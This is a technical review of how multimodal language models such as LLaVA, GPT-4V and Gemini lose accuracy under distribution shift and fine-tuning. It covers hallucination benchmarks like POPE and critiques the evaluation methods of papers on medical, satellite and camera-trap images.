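# Distribution shift and catastrophic forgetting in multimodal large language models, and their effect on reasoning

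## How multimodal models are built, and what shift, forgetting and hallucination mean

A multimodal large language model, or multimodal model, is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned documents. Many of them join two separately trained networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that continues text. Accuracy can drop under distribution shift, when images or questions differ from the training data. Further training can also damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Either problem may appear as hallucination, which is output that contradicts the image or the question, or that neither supports. A lower test score alone does not show whether the model has lost knowledge, picked up a different habit of answering, or come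 to depend less on the image.

### From an image to an answer

Much of the research uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. It has few parts, and its weights are public. Six months later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*.

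Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of two spiders and a beetle on a white wall and asks, "How many legs do these animals have in total? Answer with a number only." The correct answer is 22.

The photograph, scaled to 336 by 336 pixels, first enters the vision encoder, which LLaVA takes from CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions. One network encodes the image as a vector and another encodes the caption, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP can then classify pictures zero-shot (without examples of the task). To tell dogs from cats, for example, it encodes the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the one whose vector is closer to the picture's. LLaVA keeps only the image network, which divides the photograph into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels,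 and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch.

A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because its inputs are embeddings (vectors that stand for words or pieces of words), which have a different length and meaning. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can use. In the original LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix $W$. If $Z_v = g(X_v)$ is the encoder's output for image $X_v$, the language model receives $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives the network's widths in the 7-billion-parameter model as 1,024 at the input and 4,096 at both layers.

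The 576 converted vectors are combined with the embeddings of the question in one sequence. Vicuna, a language model tuned for conversation, uses that sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The language model gets all its information about the photograph from those 576 vectors. If they do not distinguish a spider from a beetle, its answer can only be a guess based on the wording of the question. CLIP's training also does little to make the encoder record details that captions usually omit, such as the number of legs an animal has.

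### Which parts training changes

| Stage | Data | Vision encoder | Projector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pre-training | Captioned images for CLIP, text for the language model | Trained | Not yet present | Trained |
| Feature alignment | 595,000 captioned images (LLaVA), 558,000 (LLaVA-1.5) | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| Visual instruction tuning | 158,000 examples (LLaVA), 665,000 (LLaVA-1.5) | Frozen | Trained | Trained |

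"Frozen" means that the encoder's weights stay fixed after its own pre-training. If a LLaVA model classifies images worse after instruction tuning, its encoder still computes the same image vectors as before, so the decline must come from the projector or the language model.

Liu and colleagues used a text-only version of GPT-4 to write the 158,000 instruction examples, which are conversations, descriptions, and reasoning questions with answers. They gave it the captions and object positions of photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. GPT-4 never received the photographs, so any detail it added to the captions was a guess, and LLaVA trained on those guesses as correct answers.

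Both LLaVA stages use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. For an answer made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, x_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights and $x_{<i}$ for the answer so far. The loss falls whenever the probability of "22" rises. It falls just as far if the model has merely picked up that questions about legs tend to have the answer 22.

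In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A program could award 1 for "22" and 0 for anything else, without checking the chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) that led to the answer. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\log P(z)/Q(z)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

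LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, changes which weights are trained, and it works with either kind of training. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed while training adjusts two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) adds such matrices to every linear layer of the language model and merges them into the weights after each task. The model's behaviour can still change while $W_0$ is fixed, because $BA$ alters the output of every layer it is added to.

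### Distribution shift

Suppose $P$ is the distribution of the training data and $Q$ is the distribution of the test data. Each example consists of an image $X_v$, a question $X_t$ and a correct answer $Y$. A distribution shift exists when $P(X_v, X_t, Y) \neq Q(X_v, X_t, Y)$. Data from $P$ are in-distribution, and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution.

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies shifts by which part of the input changes. In a visual shift, the images differ strongly, $D(P_{X_v}\|Q_{X_v}) \gg 0$, while the questions stay about the same, $D(P_{X_t}\|Q_{X_t}) \approx 0$, where $D$ is a divergence such as KL. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then tested on cartoons. A text shift is the reverse. Oh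 and colleagues create one by translating English questions into languages such as Korean and Hindi while keeping the images the same. In a joint shift, both images and questions change.

The relation between input and answer can also change, even if every input looks familiar. This is called concept shift. The joint distribution factors into $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and concept shift changes only the second factor. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts news into local and world, where the same article changes category when the newspaper is in another city. Better perception does not help with concept shift. If every correct answer flipped in a two-label task, a model that had mastered the old rule would score zero.

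With multimodal models, it is often unclear which training data should count as $P$. Oh and colleagues use the instruction-tuning data, but a cartoon may be unusual in LLaVA's instruction data and common among the images CLIP was trained on. Choosing $P$ is even harder for closed models. In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) could not inspect GPT-4V's training data, so in addition to testing it on existing datasets, they created their own shifts by taking images from domains where it did well and adding noise or changing their style.

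### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Srivastava and colleagues credit the idea to McCloskey and Cohen (1989). The usual measure is accuracy on the old task before the new training minus accuracy afterwards. If accuracy drops from 80% to 55%, forgetting is 25 percentage points. A negative result means the new training improved accuracy on the old task, which researchers call backward transfer.

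When an old task has several tests, the amount of forgetting measured depends on how the scores are averaged. Srivastava and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest score. If a model scores 80% and 40% on two tests, then 80% and 20% after further training, its ordinary average falls by 10 points and its harmonic mean falls by about 21.

In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrate catastrophic forgetting in a small experiment with ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier with no language model. They trained it on half the classes of a dataset for 100 passes through the data, then on the other half for 100 more. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this meant five kinds of object followed by five others. Accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero on all four datasets they tried.

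Random guessing among ten labels would be right about 10% of the time, so an accuracy of zero means the network had stopped producing the old labels altogether. Zhai and colleagues explain this by a collapse in the final layer, where the classes missing from the new data become indistinguishable from one another. The earlier layers might still have told the old objects apart, but accuracy alone cannot show whether they did. The same uncertainty applies to Zhai and colleagues' main experiment, in which they fine-tuned LLaVA as an image classifier.

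### Hallucination, grounding and POPE

Zhai and colleagues use a common division of hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which have no verifiable connection to it. For the photograph of the spiders, "three beetles on a wall" would be an intrinsic hallucination and "the beetle escaped from a laboratory" would be an extrinsic one.

Their own cases are less clear-cut. When asked to name the single object in a picture, a model called LENS listed eight of the ten possible labels, which they class as an intrinsic hallucination. Their extrinsic example comes from InstructBLIP, another multimodal model, which answered "a picture of a fish in a tank" where the expected label was "aquarium fish", though that description may well be true. Both models failed to answer in the requested form, so counting such cases as hallucinations mixes disobeyed instructions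 with false statements about images.

Object hallucination, in which a model mentions an object that is not in the image, is narrower and easier to count. An older metric, CHAIR, is the share of the objects in a caption that are absent from the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found CHAIR sensitive to the prompt. LLaVA's share rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a brief description instead of a short caption. They proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which the model answers yes or no to questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?"

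POPE asks six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It chooses the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, by their frequency in the dataset (the "popular" version), or by how often they accompany what is in the picture, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen scene (which Li and colleagues call the "adversarial" version). InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular and 74.4% on the adversarial one, while it still recognised about 93% of the objects that were present. Much instruction data is also built from COCO photographs, so unfamiliar images are a poor explanation for these errors.

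The main POPE score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). Always answering "yes" would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA scored 67.0% on the adversarial version and answered "yes" 99.1% of the time. Li and colleagues report that LLaVA's F1 barely varied across four wordings of the question and count this as a sign that POPE is stable. This evidence is weak, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% under any wording.

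In their LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues attribute the habit to a lack of yes-or-no questions in LLaVA's training data. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.2% on the adversarial version, against 70.1% for LLaVA in their own test. If their explanation is right, much of the original failure came from how LLaVA answered questions rather than an inability to recognise objects. But LLaVA-1.5 also had a new projector and sharper input images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

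POPE's labels contain errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of seventeen by average F1 dropped to tenth. In *SpecLook* (2026), 234 answers that a system gave after one view of the image were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were discarded as ambiguous. Many recent models also exceed 90% on both kinds of question, which leaves little room to measure differences of a point or two.

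Even a correct "no" does not show that the model used the image. Grounding is the degree to which an answer depends on the relevant content of the image, and testing it requires paired questions or altered images. HallusionBench, a 2024 test, does this with 1,129 questions about 346 images, arranged in control groups. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that in the original evaluation, GPT-4V got 31.4% of the question pairs right and no other model reached 16%. Those models are now old, but the paired design still detects answers that come from the language model's learned associations instead of the image.

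### Where a reasoning error can enter

To answer 22, a model has to identify two spiders and a beetle, recall that spiders have eight legs and beetles six, work out 2 × 8 + 6, and print a bare number. An error of perception, such as taking one spider for a beetle, gives 20. An error of recall, such as remembering six legs for a spider, gives 18. An error of inference, such as counting the spiders' legs only once, gives 14. A model that writes "The animals have twenty-two legs between them" has reasoned correctly but not followed the instruction to print a bare number, so a program that searches for the digits will mark it wrong.

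Models can also fail to follow instructions by answering too briefly. Liu and colleagues show that InstructBLIP replied only "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual. They attribute this to training on short answers with prompts that did not specify the format.

A wrong answer often doesn't show what caused it. A model that mistook the spiders for beetles would also answer 18, even if it knew how many legs a spider has. Two more questions can separate the cases. The first is how many legs a spider has, asked without any image. The second is the original question, with the photograph replaced by the sentence "There are two spiders and a beetle on the wall." If the model answers both correctly but still gets the photograph wrong, it probably misread the image.

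## GPT-4V and three other models on thirteen image datasets

In December 2023, Han and colleagues published what they describe as the first evaluation of GPT-4V under distribution shift. They tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, and three other models on thirteen existing datasets. The other models were Google's Gemini Pro Vision, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and a small version of CLIP. All four models are now several generations old, but their scores are hard to interpret for reasons that also apply to tests of newer models.

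### The datasets and the prompt

The study classes seven of the datasets as natural images. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of subject. Office-Home and DomainNet also show each kind of subject in several styles, with 65 and 345 kinds respectively. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. FMoW consists of satellite images labelled by land use. TerraIncognita and iWildCam contain wildlife pictures from camera traps, unattended cameras left in the field.

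Four datasets are medical. Camelyon17 contains images of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, labelled tumour or normal. HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions. NIH-Chest and COVID contain chest X-rays. The last two of the thirteen datasets come from a collection called DrugOOD and contain drawings of molecules labelled active or inactive.

For every image, the multimodal models received the question "What is in this image?" and a list of the dataset's classes. They had to reply with one class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and their reasoning, in that order. Reasoning written after an answer can't help the model reach it, and the two sometimes disagreed. For a painting of a skeleton playing a guitar, GPT-4V chose "person" with a confidence of 0.95, then justified the choice by describing the guitar's strings and tuning pegs. The correct label was "guitar", so GPT-4V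 chose the wrong class despite recognising the object.

OpenAI's daily limits allowed about 180 images per dataset at first, and about 1,800 after the company raised them. The table gives percentage accuracy on the larger samples. "Guessing" is the expected accuracy of picking a class at random.

| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | GPT-4V | Gemini | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | Images GPT-4V answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
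| PACS | 7 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 1,797 |
| VLCS | 5 | 20.0 | 80.9 (printed as 88.8) | 83.8 | 85.2 | 80.8 | 1,799 |
| Office-Home | 65 | 1.5 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 70.3 | 77.8 | 1,800 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 0.3 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 37.0 | 58.2 | 1,710 |
| FMoW | 62 | 1.6 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 14.7 | 16.1 | 1,800 |
| TerraIncognita | 10 | 10.0 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 21.4 | 1,800 |
| iWildCam | 323 | 0.3 | 26.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 1,787 |
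| Camelyon17 | 2 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 1,799 |
| HAM10000 | 7 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 1,606 |
| NIH-Chest | 15 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 535 |
| COVID | 3 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 51.5 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 1,216 |
| DrugOOD (by assay) | 2 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 848 |
| DrugOOD (by scaffold) | 2 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 1,258 |

GPT-4V did well on everyday objects, even when they were drawn or painted. It was much weaker on satellite and camera-trap images, though still far above guessing. On Camelyon17, NIH-Chest and the two molecular datasets it was within two points of guessing.

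The number of options also mattered. LLaVA-1.5 uses a larger CLIP encoder than the CLIP model in this comparison, yet it scored lower on DomainNet and iWildCam, where it had to choose from more than 300 names. On TerraIncognita, which has only ten names, it scored more than twice as high as CLIP. Some of its errors on the long lists may therefore come from difficulty selecting an answer rather than difficulty recognising the object.

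### Whether the scores measure distribution shift

Han and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so they inferred partly from accuracy which datasets resembled it. Because every model did well on PACS and VLCS, they suggested that the training data had included similar images.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on this inference. They used ControlNet, a tool for steering image generators, to produce restyled versions of PACS, VLCS and Office-Home that no model could have trained on. All four models scored above 90% on the new PACS and VLCS images. Han and colleagues again suggest that the images may have been in the training data, which contradicts their reason for generating them. Only Office-Home became harder, with GPT-4V falling from 88.9% to 75.5% and Gemini from 92.2% to 79.4%. Adding random noise to the original pictures had little effect, and GPT-4V's score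 on Office-Home fell by just 1.5 points.

Low accuracy can also result from an unclear prompt. For the molecules, the options were "active" and "inactive", and GPT-4V wrote in one reply that a chemical structure has no such state. Han and colleagues then used a longer prompt telling the model to act as a chemistry expert, which raised accuracy from 51.4% to 52.5%. However, this prompt described activity as chemical reactivity, while DrugOOD concerns how strongly a molecule binds to a drug target. Even a chemist could not have answered reliably, because neither prompt named the target.

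Han and colleagues also tested the models on up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified. CLIP scores zero on these images by construction, so any model that makes different mistakes looks better. The selection probably lowers LLaVA's score too, since LLaVA relies on a CLIP encoder and is likely to misclassify some of the same images. On the Office-Home images that CLIP misclassified, GPT-4V scored 77.4% and LLaVA 40.6%.

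On the images that CLIP misclassified in Camelyon17 and both molecular datasets, all of GPT-4V's and Gemini's answers were correct, while LLaVA scored between 0% and 2.8%. On random samples of the same three datasets, GPT-4V was right only about half the time. Han and colleagues present the results on CLIP's errors as evidence of GPT-4V's robustness, but it is likelier that CLIP gave nearly every image the same label and GPT-4V gave nearly every image the other one. The images CLIP got wrong would then all have the label that GPT-4V favoured. A model that always answers "tumour" will score 100% on a set made up entirely of tumours and 50% on balanced data.

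### Failed queries and a misprinted score

Han and colleagues excluded images from the accuracy calculation when GPT-4V returned no usable answer. On NIH-Chest, GPT-4V answered 535 of 1,800 queries and got 45 right, for a reported accuracy of 8.4%. Counting the unanswered queries as errors would lower its accuracy to 2.5% on NIH-Chest and from 31.3% to 21.1% on COVID.

Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V may have failed to answer because of usage limits, service faults, network problems or images too unfamiliar for it to interpret. Random technical faults would not bias the score, but failures on difficult images would inflate it. Difficulty can't explain all of the failures. GPT-4V answered only 739 of the 1,800 restyled PACS images and got 98.9% of those right.

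The study also understates how much the results differ between the small and large samples. GPT-4V scored 83.3% on DomainNet with the small sample and 68.0% with the large one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The paper gives GPT-4V's accuracy on VLCS as 0.888, but also reports 1,455 correct answers out of 1,799, which is 0.809. CLIP's count is also 1,455, so the count could be a copying error and the accuracy correct. GPT-4V's other results favour 0.809, since it scored 0.797 on the small sample and 0.810 with added noise.

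The higher figure is also used in GPT-4V's average over the five datasets of DomainBed, a standard benchmark for methods that train on some domains and are tested on another. Replacing it with 0.809 lowers the average from 0.777 to 0.761. That is still well above the 0.689 of the best such method, but those methods trained on specified domains, while GPT-4V may have trained on images much like the test set.

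### In-context examples as a mitigation

In-context examples are solved examples placed in the prompt. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so they cannot cause catastrophic forgetting, and they work with closed models that outsiders cannot fine-tune.

Han and colleagues tested labelled examples in the prompt on four datasets where GPT-4V had done badly. For each dataset, they picked two classes and two domains, such as two hospitals. The prompt contained one labelled image of each class from the first domain, then an unlabelled image from the second. They report gains of 3.7% on Camelyon17, 8.4% on COVID, 2.4% on DrugOOD (by assay) and 16.67% on NIH-Chest.

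One of their cases shows why a corrected answer is weak evidence of better reasoning. Without examples, GPT-4V diagnosed pneumonia in a healthy chest X-ray and described increased opacity in the lower lungs. With two examples, it classified the same X-ray as normal and described the lungs as clear. Its confidence was 0.85 both times. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, though each fits its answer.

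The choice of examples turned out to matter a great deal. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, compared three ways of choosing them, mainly with Gemini and 450 images per dataset. They drew the examples at random, took the ones most similar to the test image, or used their own method, InvariantSelectPR. For the second option, an encoder such as CLIP turns each image $x$ into a vector $z(x)$, and the program chooses the labelled image $x_j$ with the highest cosine similarity to the test image $x_q$:

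$$\mathrm{sim}(x_q, x_j) = \frac{z(x_q)\cdot z(x_j)}{\|z(x_q)\|\,\|z(x_j)\|}.$$

InvariantSelectPR uses the same search but first fine-tunes the encoder on labelled images from the source domains. The loss rewards correct classification. It also brings the encoder's representations of same-class images closer together, including images from different hospitals, and moves those of different classes apart. Accuracy with one example, in per cent, was as follows.

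| Choice of example | Camelyon17 | HAM10000 | NIH-Chest | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.2 | 32.6 | 13.3 | 52.8 |
| Random | 53.9 | 25.7 | 9.0 | 44.5 |
| Most similar | 59.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 | 51.7 |
| InvariantSelectPR | 62.8 | 40.9 | 13.4 | 54.2 |

A random example lowered Gemini's performance on three datasets and hardly changed it on the fourth. But on HAM10000, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus improved with all three methods, so a bad example does not harm every model.

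Zhou and colleagues also tried 50 different examples with each of 77 Camelyon17 images. For 73 of the images, at least one example led to the right answer, and they infer a potential gain of 40 points. This greatly overstates what selecting examples could achieve, because with two possible answers and 50 attempts, random guessing would almost certainly be right at least once for every image. The experiment does show that Gemini's answer to the same image often depended on which example preceded it.

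With seven examples, InvariantSelectPR raised Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 by 34.2 points. But a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on the source domains gained 32.4 points without Gemini, so most of the improvement could come from the labelled data used to train the encoder. If that encoder retrieves seven tumour images for a tumour, Gemini only has to repeat their label. Predicting the most common label among the retrieved images would have tested this.

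Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, do without labelled data on an easier task, separating tissue from background on microscope slides. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, first looks for likely areas of each kind, then selects one patch of tissue and one of background from the same slide as examples for classifying every other patch. Jain and colleagues measured the result with the Dice score, twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined size.

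On 32 difficult slides, the examples raised the 2-billion-parameter model's Dice score from 0.470 to 0.819 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.768 to 0.846. The smaller model labelled less background as tissue but missed more real tissue. On 75 slides chosen less selectively, the examples slightly lowered the larger model's score for all three stains. The examples seem useful mainly where the model fails without them. Taking them from the same slide as the test image also removes any difference in stain or scanner between the two.

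### Newer models on tissue and satellite images

Newer general models classify tissue images more accurately than GPT-4V did, although the tests use different datasets. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. The model distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 70% accuracy when given single patches and 86% when given groups of similar patches. A specialised pathology encoder formed the groups, so the 86% does not measure Gemini's ability alone.

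Zhang and colleagues' own system reached 91%. Gemini describes the tissue without mentioning stain colour or brightness, a text encoder turns the description into a vector, and a simple classifier trained on labelled patches classifies it. The comparison with the direct answers is uneven because those used no labelled training data. A second experiment gives better evidence that the text helps with distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on normal tissue from one hospital and tumours from the other, then reversed the hospitals for the test. The text-based system lost no accuracy, but classifiers built on specialised pathology encoders ranked almost every tumour below the normal tissue unless the stain colours were standardised first, which suggests they had learned to recognise the hospital.

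Finer distinctions remain hard. *EviPathBench* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash scored 63.5% and 67.7% on the benchmark's two patch recognition tasks, where guessing would score 25%. Patho-R1 and Quilt-LLaVA, both specialised in pathology, scored 20–22% and about 7%. Quilt-LLaVA's score is so far below guessing that it suggests many answers were unusable, which makes it a poor measure of the model's pathology knowledge.

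Whole slides are even harder. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-5 reached 15.5% balanced accuracy (the average over classes) on slides from TCGA, a public cancer archive, when it received patches. It reached 32.3% when it could navigate the slide and choose where to look, so part of the original failure came from the patches it was given.

*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares Google's Gemma 3 with MedGemma, its medically trained relative, on nine kinds of bowel tissue. MedGemma scored 40.6% and Gemma 35.5%, while guessing would score 11.1%. However, MedGemma was worse at identifying tumours, with an F1 of 0.39 against Gemma's 0.56, and it almost never identified normal mucosa correctly.

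Recent evidence on satellite images is thinner, and none of the studies here repeats the FMoW test. *Spectrally Distilled Representations Aligned with Instruction-Augmented LLMs for Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports limited zero-shot transfer on three other datasets for GeoChat and EarthDial, two multimodal models built for satellite data. Models that match images to captions, as CLIP does, performed better. The labels may be part of the difficulty. The prompt for Gemini 2.5 in *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) lists nineteen kinds of land, with "Pastures" and "Natural grassland and sparsely vegetated areas" as separate options. The correct choice between them depends on how the dataset's creators distinguished the two.

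### Camera traps and corrupted images

Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, measured the effect of camera-trap images more directly than Han and colleagues did. They used the same list of 96 species for clear photographs and camera-trap pictures, so the drop in accuracy can be measured even though the training data are unknown. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters fell from 56.5% to 34.2%. BioCLIP, a much smaller model trained on biological images, fell from 89.0% to 71.0%. They tested only multimodal models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the range they considered most relevant for running on field cameras. They leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

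The two drops, 22.3 and 18.0 points, are statistically indistinguishable, and Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues conclude that poor images affect both kinds of model about equally. That conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. Qwen3-VL lost a larger share of its correct answers (39%, against 20% for BioCLIP), but BioCLIP's error rate grew by a larger factor.

They counted missing answers as errors, the opposite of Han and colleagues' rule. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL failed to answer 48.7% of the camera-trap questions and scored 22.8%. Leaving those questions out would raise its score to about 44%, moving it ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model at about 35%. When the models had no list of species to choose from, 5.9–9.6% of their answers were hallucinated species with plausible Latin names.

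Tests with corrupted images suggest that Han and colleagues' random noise was a mild challenge. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven open models on images with 133 kinds and strengths of corruption. Strong noise and compression often did little harm. A mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered scores by about 8 points on MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning. Enlarging or warping the image lowered scores by up to 34 points. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports substantial instability even after padding the border or shifting the picture by a few pixels.

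Saxena and colleagues also ran every test without images. They define visual gain as accuracy with the clean image minus accuracy with no image, which shows how much accuracy a corruption could take away. The nine main models had an average visual gain of about 47 points on MMBench, but only about 12 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, and Saxena and colleagues infer that perception depends on colour while reasoning does not. As a share of visual gain, however, the losses are about 22% and 12%. Much of the apparent robustness on MMMU-Pro, the reasoning test, arises because the models gained little from its images even in their original colours.

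## Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar images and questions

GPT-4V recognised cartoons and sketches of everyday objects but did little better than guessing on tissue patches and drawings of molecules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for the step at which models fail on such images. Oh and colleagues derived a formula relating a model's loss to the distance between its training data and the new data.

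### Misread labels, weak features or poor mapping

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 20 datasets, including most of those Han and colleagues had used. Their description of the results on nine medical and molecular datasets as nearly random is too sweeping, since GPT-4V scored 53% on one of them, the skin lesion dataset HAM10000, where guessing would score about 14%.

Researchers have considered three explanations for this drop in accuracy. A model might misunderstand the labels, such as "active" for a molecule. Its vision encoder might fail to capture the differences between classes. Or the model might understand the labels and capture the differences but not know which features go with which label, which they call mapping deficiency. For example, a model could know that melanoma is a skin cancer and encode the shape and colour of a mole, but never have learned which shapes and colours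 suggest melanoma.

To test the first explanation, that the models misunderstand the labels, Zhang and colleagues wrote longer prompts that described the field, told the model what expertise to apply and explained each class. Average accuracy over the nine datasets rose from 43.3% to 47.0% for Gemini, but fell from 48.8% to 44.2% for LLaVA and from 38.3% to 19.8% for GPT-4V. They conclude that misunderstood labels are unlikely to be a serious problem.

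The averages hide large changes in both directions. LLaVA gained 25.8 points on HAM10000, while GPT-4V scored between 2% and 6% on three of the four molecular datasets. Those datasets have only two classes, so guessing should get about half the answers right. GPT-4V probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time. If so, its scores are weak evidence of whether it understood the labels.

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, adds newer models and a more direct test of comprehension. GPT-4o wrote questions about each prompt, other models answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged at least 9, while the same answers in shuffled order averaged 3 or less. But GPT-2, a small text model from 2019, averaged up to 6.7, so a model can do fairly well by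 repeating parts of the prompt. A model that can read that a tumour has irregular cells also may not recognise those cells in an image.

The conference version's table of longer prompts contains a likely error. Its longer-prompt scores for GPT-4 and Gemini are identical to those from 2024, but the table subtracts the ordinary-prompt scores of newer models from them. The reported changes therefore seem to compare different generations of the same model.

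### What a linear probe can show

Zhang and colleagues tested the second explanation with a linear probe. They kept CLIP frozen and trained a linear classifier on its image vectors, using labelled examples from each dataset. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the vectors must contain enough information to separate the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows the best earlier results for specialised methods listed in the conference version.

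| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | GPT-4V | Gemini | Probe on CLIP | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 21.9 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 84.0 | 96.5 |
| NIH-Chest | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 74.0 | 29.4 |
| COVID X-rays | 0.0 | 23.9 | 39.0 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| COVID CT scans | 50.0 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 83.0 | 93.0 |
| DrugOOD (by assay) | 29.2 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 76.0 | 82.1 |
| DrugOOD (by size) | 30.8 | 43.2 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
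| FMoW | 21.1 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 100.0 | 38.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual features are probably good enough, but two of the probe's scores are hard to believe. The probe, a linear classifier, got every FMoW satellite image right, while the best specialised method reached 38%. It also scored 74% on NIH-Chest, where the earlier best was 29.4%. The earlier results may use different measures, but gaps this large suggest that the probe had an easier task with fewer classes, or that some test images were too similar to its training images.

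The probe also had labelled examples, which GPT-4V and Gemini did not. It is fairest to compare it with zero-shot CLIP, which starts from the same kind of image vectors but matches them to class names. On HAM10000, accuracy rises from 21.9% with zero-shot CLIP to 84.0% with the probe, which suggests that much of CLIP's failure there comes from matching images to class names. It is unknown whether this applies to GPT-4V, because its encoder is not public.

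In their study of example selection, Zhou and colleagues blame the vision encoder instead. They note that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on medical images is barely above guessing, but poor matching could cause that too. Both groups could be partly right. A trained classifier can detect a faint difference between tumour and normal tissue, while a search for similar images may depend mostly on stain colour. The vectors would then contain the information, but not prominently enough for the search to use it.

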